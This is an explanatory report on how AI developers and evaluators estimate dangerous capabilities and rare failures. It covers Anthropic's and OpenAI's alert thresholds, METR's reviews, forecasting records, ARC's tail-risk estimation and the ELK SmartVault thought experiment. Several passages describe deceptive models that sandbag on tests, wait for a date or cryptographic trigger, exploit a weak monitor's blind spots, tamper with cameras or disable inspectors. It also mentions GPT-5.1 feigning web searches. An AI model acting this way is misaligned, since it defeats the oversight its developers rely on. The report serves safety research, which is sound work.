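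OpenAI responded with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. It gave only a small group of separately approved users access to a version that refuses fewer hacking requests, and it expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour. It has also begun preparing for a model that is Critical in biology by developing four scenarios to analyse in detail. In practice, High therefore serves as an alert level for Critical. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, credits OpenAI with admitting that the model had reached High for self-improvement, but doubts that the precautions would be enough when it mattered most.

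Anthropic has moved away from alarms with fixed triggers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports arguing that the risk from its models is acceptable. It also no longer promises to keep risk below a fixed level whatever its competitors do. It reasons that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI, a research organisation, thinks it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't keep. But a company under commercial pressure will find it easier to dispute a warning when there is no agreed trigger.

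Anthropic has delayed a release because of a dangerous ability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited group of partners for cyberdefence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints Amodei's statement, in which he estimates that Anthropic lost a significant part of a lead of several months because of the delay. He also says that the company's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them.

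An alert level is useful only if the safeguards it triggers are running. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that part of its filtering had been missing for 11 months without the company noticing, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

The hardest threshold to apply has been the one for automated AI research. Anthropic worries that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that every other danger arrives sooner. Under its policy, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold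 (9 × 9).

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report that month did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. By August, models were scoring so well on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks that the tests could no longer show which of two strong models was better. Anthropic rated the risk as low, though according to rud.is, with less conviction than before.

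METR then spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, although people are poor judges of their own productivity.

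METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, by her reading, Anthropic had crossed it.

The disagreement comes partly from how Anthropic defined the threshold. A speed can only be measured over a period, and after a year the confidence interval still includes values above and below two. Anthropic's policy allows it to act when it only expects a doubling, which would help, but the warning then depends on a forecast. METR published its review 16 weeks after the date its judgement applied to, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more models.

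Outsiders would have found the acceleration even harder to see. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain. Readers also cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

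Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show competitors how to speed up. McCandlish also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Forecasting what the next model will do

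To set a safety margin, a developer has to forecast how much models will improve before the next test. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, and some of their forecasts are old enough to check.

The simplest is to extend a trend. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using the length of the tasks that a model can complete. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model. In a simplified form,

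$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and there were signs of a faster pace, closer to four months, since 2024.

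Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, can be used to check both trends. For a leading model at that date, the seven-month trend, based on the longer record, implies a horizon of about two hours, and the faster, more recent four-month trend implies about four. METR measured 4 hours and 49 minutes, which is more than double the first forecast and close to the second. However, METR's confidence interval ran from under two hours to over 20, so the measurement was too imprecise to rule out either trend. The interval was so wide partly because few of the test tasks were long enough to challenge the model.

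A developer can also use small models to predict how a large model will perform before paying to train it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023. It trained a series of models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitted a curve relating computing power to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, sorted by difficulty into groups. Those predictions were good too, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

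However, loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a developer looking for danger needs to know about particular abilities, which are harder to predict. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on specific tasks followed a smooth, predictable trend only 39% of the time. In the other cases, it could jump, stall or fall as models grew. Much of what recent models can do also comes from training by reward, which happens after the stage these curves describe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument.

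Panels of people can consider evidence that extrapolated trends leave out, but they have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) how AI systems would perform on four benchmarks. When the institute checked the forecasts in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

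The institute found a similar error in forecasts about a more dangerous ability. It asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when an AI system would match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030. Tests later indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, before the institute published the forecasts. The same specialists thought such a system would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. A government that had planned around their dates would have prepared for this risk at least five years too late.

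Forecasts were still too low in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows AI progress closely, had expected AI to speed up development by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, but METR estimated a factor of roughly 2 for Anthropic. Forecasters could overcorrect, but based on the record so far, a developer that relies on a panel should set its alarm threshold lower than the panel's median suggests.

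AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals, at least on the questions used to compare them. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives bots and professionals the same questions about coming events, and the bots search for information and produce probabilities without human help. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports the latest comparison. On questions from May to August, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in spring 2025. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, so a 20-point lead on a yes-or-no question means giving the eventual outcome a probability about a fifth higher.

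This makes forecasts much cheaper, so a developer could ask bots hundreds of questions about each new model instead of the few it could afford to ask a panel. However, Metaculus can only score questions whose answers will be known soon, and most of them concern familiar kinds of events. The tie is therefore good evidence that bots can predict next quarter's benchmark scores, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee a type of failure nobody has recorded.

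These methods mostly predict what a model will be able to do. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to predict how a model will behave once people are using it. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use of their data and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off before a reply, had a newer model write the reply, and used another model to check it for misconduct. Because the requests came from real people, they contained fewer signs that the newer model was being tested.

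The method revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI concluded that it could have found this habit the same way before release. The check was made in hindsight and the fault did little harm, but no one had thought to write a test for this behaviour.

Old conversations are a less reliable guide to a new model's behaviour when it can do much more than its predecessor, partly because people give it different work. A model acting as an agent also changes files and websites as it goes, so a recording of an older model's actions soon stops matching the situation the new model would face. Even a realistic sample of conversations will miss behaviour that is rare enough.

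### How much a reassuring result is worth

A test of a dangerous ability can only show a lower limit on what the model can do. A model that breaks into the dummy network has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more attempts. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, and an attacker may need only one. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had not let the model make several attempts and keep the best, or had not prompted it to reason step by step.

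Competent testers can reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress in biology between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. If a model is near an alert level, the choice of tester could determine whether it triggers an alert. Some models also recognise tests and may deliberately underperform on them. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in its August report.

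Tests just before release also miss the risks of internal use, which METR has begun to examine directly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR's review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment shows how these weaknesses affect an overall judgement. In its August report, Anthropic argued that misaligned models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, because it thought its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it had missed. It also expected its monitoring and other controls to stop much of the harm a misaligned model might attempt. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

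In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, on METR's behalf, that the risk was probably low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

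Their most serious doubt was whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. An all-clear is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have failed to get it. Suppose that 5% of models like these are dangerous, and that an assessment clears 99% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.99} \approx 4\%,$$

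so the assessment has barely changed anything. If it cleared only 10% of dangerous models, the figure would fall to about 0.5%. Nobody knows the real rates, and METR's doubt amounts to a suspicion that Anthropic's assessment is closer to the first case than the second.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company was reviewing the text.

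METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also weaken as the models improve. If the risk is low mainly because a model can't yet do enough damage, that judgement doesn't apply to a more capable successor. Two weeks after publishing this review, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

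## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A clean test record is weak evidence about rare failures, even when a model makes no attempt to hide them. Suppose that a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs. It will pass $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

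After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A failure rate that high would produce 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same request safely thousands of times before it gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models that had been through safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so testing only the most likely answers would have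 missed the difference between the two models. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so some of these cases may be mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would make about one such mistake per request.

### Why searching for the failure can fail

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to estimate the probability of a failure without having to observe one. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines an AI engineering assistant, $M$, that reads a project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$. Descriptions come from a distribution $D$, which specifies how likely each one is. A catastrophe detector, $C$, examines the suggested action and returns 1 if it would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it would not. The task is to estimate

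$$P_{x \sim D}\big(C(M(x)) = 1\big).$$

If the developer had a good detector, it could check every suggestion and block the bad ones. ARC assumes that the developer could afford to run the detector during training, but not on every suggestion once the assistant was in wide use. In some emergencies, blocking an action might also be catastrophic.

Developers currently use adversarial training, in which they look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. But they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a user may stumble on one they missed, or an attacker may find one by searching harder. A deceptive system, which behaves well in tests so that it can do harm later, would also try to recognise the developer's inputs as tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year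 is 2032.

Deceptive systems could still make mistakes. If one mistook a test for a real opportunity once in a trillion inputs, no developer could run enough tests to see it happen. But a harmless system would suggest a catastrophic action far less often, because a working plan for a doomsday device is too complicated to produce by accident. If the harmless system's rate were $10^{-40}$, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million and still distinguish the two. ARC therefore thinks that even rough estimates would be useful, provided they can account for mistakes nobody has observed.

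### Importance sampling

Engineers have long used importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare events. They make the event more common, count how often it happens, and then correct for the change.

For example, suppose a model fails only when a message contains two particular unusual words. Each word appears in one message in 1,000, independently of the other, so the model fails on one message in a million. A tester with 1,000 ordinary messages would almost certainly see no failures. If the tester instead writes messages in which each word appears one time in ten, about ten of the 1,000 will cause a failure. Each word is now 100 times as common as in ordinary messages, so a message containing both is 10,000 times as common. The tester therefore counts each failure as one ten-thousandth of a failure and estimates a failure rate of $10 \times 0.0001 / 1{,}000$, or one in a million,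 which matches the true rate.

In general, if $p(x)$ is the probability of an input under the real distribution and $q(x)$ its probability under the altered one, the tester draws $n$ inputs from $q$ and calculates

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C(M(x_i)).$$

This is correct on average as long as $q$ gives some chance to every input that causes a failure. But the tester needs to know roughly which inputs those are. If a third word also caused failures and the tester had not made it more common, the estimate would probably be too low, and the tester could not tell from the results.

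### Modelling what happens inside the network

The alternative is to examine how the network works. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. A researcher can describe the whole distribution of activations that $D$ would produce, instead of following one input at a time.

The researcher starts with the distribution of inputs and calculates the average and spread of the first layer's activations, and how they vary together. The true distribution of these activations may have a complicated shape, so the researcher replaces it with the closest multidimensional bell curve. The researcher then calculates how the second layer would transform that bell curve, approximates the result in the same way, and continues to the last layer. If the detector $C$ is also a neural network, the researcher can add its layers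 to the end of the model. The estimate is the probability of the answer "catastrophic" under the final distribution.

This method can give a probability for an event that nobody has observed. ARC imagines a detector that flags an action only if its internal representation is too large in 20 directions at once. If the representation is too large in each direction one time in 100, independently of the others, the probability that it is too large in all 20 is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$.

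### Wu and Hilton's comparison

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested both approaches on language models with one, two and four layers. Their harmless stand-in for catastrophe was the model choosing one particular token (a word or piece of a word) to come next in a text. They tried eight kinds of input, including random English words, strings of hexadecimal characters and fragments of Python code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They selected up to 256 tokens that the model chose at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

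Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times per estimate, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once. Wu and Hilton compared four methods:

- One form of importance sampling adjusted each position in the input separately, favouring tokens that made the target more likely.
- Another changed the input one token at a time in a guided random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that worked together.
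- A method that modelled activations split the model's last internal state into two parts and combined the first part from one input with the second part from another. If the parts are independent, 65,000 real inputs provide over four billion artificial ones.
- A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

They measured error with a formula based on the ratio between the true probability $p$ and the estimate $q$:

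$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The measure gives a perfect estimate a score of zero, an estimate ten times too high about 1.4, and one ten times too low about 6.7. This suits safety work, where underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. Ordinary squared error would be useless here, because it would rate an estimate of one in a billion as almost perfect even if the true probability were one in 100,000.

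| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate approach at every model size. Its random-walk version did best on the two larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them. Recombining internal states did better than guessing but worse than importance sampling, even with many more samples, which suggests that the two parts being recombined were not independent. All the scores include a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted to each method's estimates, and even the best methods' estimates were often far from the true probabilities.

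Wu and Hilton still see a reason to study activations. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled number that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that produces a given hash would be practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. But anyone who understood the function could treat its output as random and estimate the probability as one in $2^{256}$. A deceptive system that responded only to a secret signal might present a similar problem.

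### When the pieces are not independent

Modelling one layer at a time has a serious flaw, which ARC illustrates with a network that compares two copies of the same value. Let $h(x)$ be a complicated function that equals 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The first layer computes $h(x)$ and passes it on together with $x$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the network outputs 1 with probability 1.

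The layer-by-layer method gives a probability of 0.5. Its description of the activations after the first layer is too simple to record how $h(x)$ depends on $x$, so the method treats $h(x)$ as a coin toss. It treats the new calculation in the second layer as another, independent coin toss, and two tosses match half the time. If a network flagged a catastrophe only when 30 such comparisons all matched, the method could give a probability of about one in a billion for something that happened every time.

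To correct this, an estimator would have to detect that both layers do the same calculation, which requires analyzing the whole network at once. ARC considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly because it is easy to explain.

When researchers do understand the structure, they can need far fewer samples. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that flags an output only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability $10^{-18}$, so brute force would take about $10^{18}$ samples to find a single case. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results. Each condition appears only about once per million samples, so a careful tester would take a few million for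 each, which is still around 100 billion times fewer samples than brute force.

The method needs fewer tests because it assumes the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has an estimator that uses the network's structure and does at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure. The explanation can be roughly as long as the weights themselves, so it could be billions of numbers that no person could read.

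In the formal version, the network has two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$, and the estimator $G$ must estimate the average output for a given context. With $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, random sampling has an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The estimator may take about as long as running those samples, and must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(c) - \mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M(c,x)\big].$$

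Here $M$ stands for the model and its detector combined. The context prevents cheating. Without it, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, it must never assume that the behaviour it hasn't seen resembles the behaviour it has. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is zero, but the network returns 1 on all of the first 100 inputs. Random sampling would suggest an average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep the estimate of zero for the rest until something in the network's structure justified changing it. This approach makes sense for a deceptive system, which would do harm in precisely the cases that testers had not seen, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

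A method that only matched sampling would not be enough to detect very rare failures, since sampling usually misses them. ARC hopes, but has not proved, that a method good enough to match sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

One objection is that no efficient method can be accurate for every network. A network could behave catastrophically only on inputs that solve a certain logic puzzle, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can even tell, in general, whether such a puzzle has a solution. ARC replies that its estimates need only be as well informed as the process that produced the network. If training selected a puzzle with many solutions, a record of training should contain evidence of this. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation while the network trains, which it thinks might take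 about as much computing as the training.

The best evidence for the principle so far comes from networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple kind of network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The researchers followed the activations through the layers as described above, but also tracked how the distributions departed from a bell curve. For networks 256 units wide, their best methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as random sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version of their approach did worse than sampling.

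Wu and colleagues also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. Using as much computation as 5,695 random samples, their method had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million. A random sample of that size would usually contain no such event and give an estimate of zero. But trained networks remain an open problem, and they call the general conjecture "bold". The conjecture would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

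The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the search for better methods to the public in 2026. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest to estimate the average output of random networks as accurately as possible on a fixed computing budget. Contestants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best one to avoid sampling. In the first phase, with networks 32 layers deep, the leading entries mostly used variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed to entries on 17 October, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give methods like ARC's a better chance. The first phase is therefore evidence that these methods do not yet work well on deep networks, which include large language models.

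ARC had also hoped to prove the stronger claim that a mechanistic estimator can always beat random sampling by at least a small margin. This would have given it a formal goal to hand to AI systems in place of the undefined word "mechanistic". On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample does not rule out matching sampling, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only a small setback for the matching sampling principle. However, they have stopped giving priority to this line of work, which had taken about a person-year.

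A more basic difficulty is describing the structure of a trained network in a form an estimator can use. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, acknowledges that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and calls continued failure to find one a "huge red flag". The center's *AlgZoo* provides trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters for researchers to practise on, whereas large language models have billions.

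### From small tests to large-scale use

Developers can already make useful forecasts about ordinary language models by extrapolating from the inputs that come closest to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it doesn't do so in the test. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they found that it roughly follows

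$$-\ln Q(n) = A\,n^{-k},$$

where $A$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest test queries.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a poison, and one query in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Between the two, $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third each time $n$ grows tenfold, one query in 10,000 will have at least a 1-in-460 chance, and one in 100,000 will have at least a 1-in-60 chance. A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failure, but could still forecast the higher risk at 100,000.

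Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and the versions of those models without later training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A developer who needs to keep a failure below a fixed limit should leave a wide margin.

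Most of these tests measured how likely a model was to produce a particular sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate. The chance of any harmful answer is harder to measure because a model can express the same information in many ways. To estimate it, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers. They record a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add it to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more common. To keep the altered model from differing too much from the original, they also mix in the original model's choices or let it finish the answer. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it.

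This method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Ordinary sampling would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one harmful answer among that many. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. The estimates agreed with results from 10,000 ordinary samples per query, so the evidence is good for failures of about that rarity but weak for failures as rare as one in a trillion. The method also requires the altered model to fail in the same ways as the original. Making a model more willing to answer harmful requests might not reveal a hidden plan that depends on a particular date.

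### Unfamiliar inputs and unreliable detectors

Every estimate in this section applies to a particular distribution of inputs, and people may give the model different ones. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Attackers make the problem worse. If a dangerous phrase appears in one test input in a trillion, a correct estimate of the failure rate is about one in a trillion. But once somebody publishes the phrase, anyone can cause the failure at will.

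A developer can make $D$ broader by adding random variation to ordinary inputs or by including whatever an attacking AI system might write. If $D$ gave every possible input some chance, it would include every dangerous one, but most of its inputs would be gibberish, and a low failure rate on gibberish is not very reassuring. Even a broad, realistic distribution could miss an input that the developer cannot produce. ARC's example is a deceptive system that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve one day. To catch this system, the estimator would need as much information about future inputs as the system has.

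The catastrophe detector may be even harder to get right. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger system's suggestions. The weaker system would get more time, could question the stronger one and run experiments, and would flag anything it did not understand. This detector would not have to be very reliable. If a deceptive system slipped once in a trillion inputs and the detector caught one slip in 1,000, the measured rate would be $10^{-15}$, still far above what a harmless system should produce.

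The plan fails if the weaker system has no chance of recognising some kind of catastrophe and the stronger system knows this. The stronger system could then restrict itself to that kind, and its estimated risk would be as low as a harmless system's. False alarms could also make a deceptive system impossible to distinguish from a harmless one with any realistic estimate. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless action in a billion, a harmless system would be flagged 1,000 times per trillion actions, and a deceptive system that also slipped once per trillion would be flagged 1,001 times.

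The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has put less work into detectors than into estimation because it thinks the plan is more likely to fail at estimation. It hopes to strengthen an imperfect detector with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an action looks safe for the usual reasons or because the system chose it to look safe. In June 2026, someone at ARC wrote in a personal account that they could not explain how this would work and did not think any colleague could either.

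## What sensors and cameras can and cannot detect

The most direct way to find out whether an AI system has done harm is to look for the harm. If the system guards a building, for example, the owner can install cameras and check that nothing is missing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment about such a building to show how a system could lose what it was guarding while the cameras showed nothing wrong.

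### The diamond in the SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building designed to protect a diamond. It contains many sensors and a lot of machinery, such as doors and robot arms, which could stop even a sophisticated robber if used together in the right way. The owner can see the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it.

The system uses one model to predict, from recent footage, what the camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. People rate examples of this predicted footage, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches through many sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

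People can understand some of these sequences, such as shutting a door in front of a robber. Others are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the footage. If the footage shows the diamond on its pedestal, the owner approves. But the actions may have put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, or replaced the diamond with a fake.

The system doesn't need any wish to deceive to choose such actions. If $F(a)$ is the footage that the predictor expects after actions $a$, and $R$ is the rating people would give that footage, the system chooses

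$$a^* = \arg\max_a R(F(a)).$$

This formula does not include the diamond, so two plans that lead to the same footage get the same rating even if one loses the diamond. Suppose the best honest plan has a 95% chance of leaving the diamond in view, because a clever robber might still succeed. Holding a photograph in front of the lens has a 99% chance of producing the same picture, because it works whatever the robber does. The search will choose the photograph. Even a brute-force search that tries every possible sequence, which Christiano and colleagues suggest imagining, would make this choice.

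A better predictor can make the problem worse, because it would help the system avoid holding the photograph at an angle that might reveal the trick. Researchers call this kind of failure "measurement tampering" and have since recreated it in computer code.

Robbers can also make the footage differ from what is in the room. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera, showing the diamond still in the room. Suppose this takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would record the screen going up on the first five attempts. The sixth would take 31 milliseconds, just short enough to fit between two frames. A camera ten times as fast would record the screen going up through the ninth attempt.

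### Adding more sensors

The owner could install more cameras, but they would not necessarily fail independently. A convincing fake diamond would fool all of them at once.

Pointing the cameras at each other would help against simple tampering, because a robot arm covering one lens would appear on another camera's footage. However, the search would then favor plans that made all the footage look good, and it might find one that altered the recordings on the computer that stored them.

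Several kinds of sensor together are harder to fool with a single trick than one kind alone. With a scale under the pedestal, a fake diamond would have to weigh the right amount as well as look right on camera. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes an extreme case in which extra sensors would not help. An AI system secretly builds tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with imitations. If somebody broke an imitation egg, the machines would make a cracking sound and produce a yolk. Nobody can build such machines today, so for now each new kind of sensor makes deception harder.

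Human inspectors could visit the vault and examine the diamond. Christiano and colleagues treat an inspector as one more sensor, although an important one. In their worst case, the system, probably working with other AI systems, incapacitates the inspectors and writes their report for them. Inspectors are therefore useful only while they are safe from the system and can report in a way it cannot control.

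The owner could also hide some sensors and keep their readings out of the system's training and search. A search that uses only the main camera's footage doesn't favor plans that also fool a hidden microphone, so it might select the photograph trick even though the microphone would still record the robbery. This check fails if one trick happens to fool both sensors, or if a robber sets out to fool all of them.

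Hidden sensors are less reliable if the owner uses them to train a model that answers questions about the vault. The model might detect the sensors, or guess their locations from the owner's past behaviour. It could then predict what they would show and give whatever answer a person with all the readings would believe. The Alignment Research Center thinks this might take little more computation than doing the same for a single camera.

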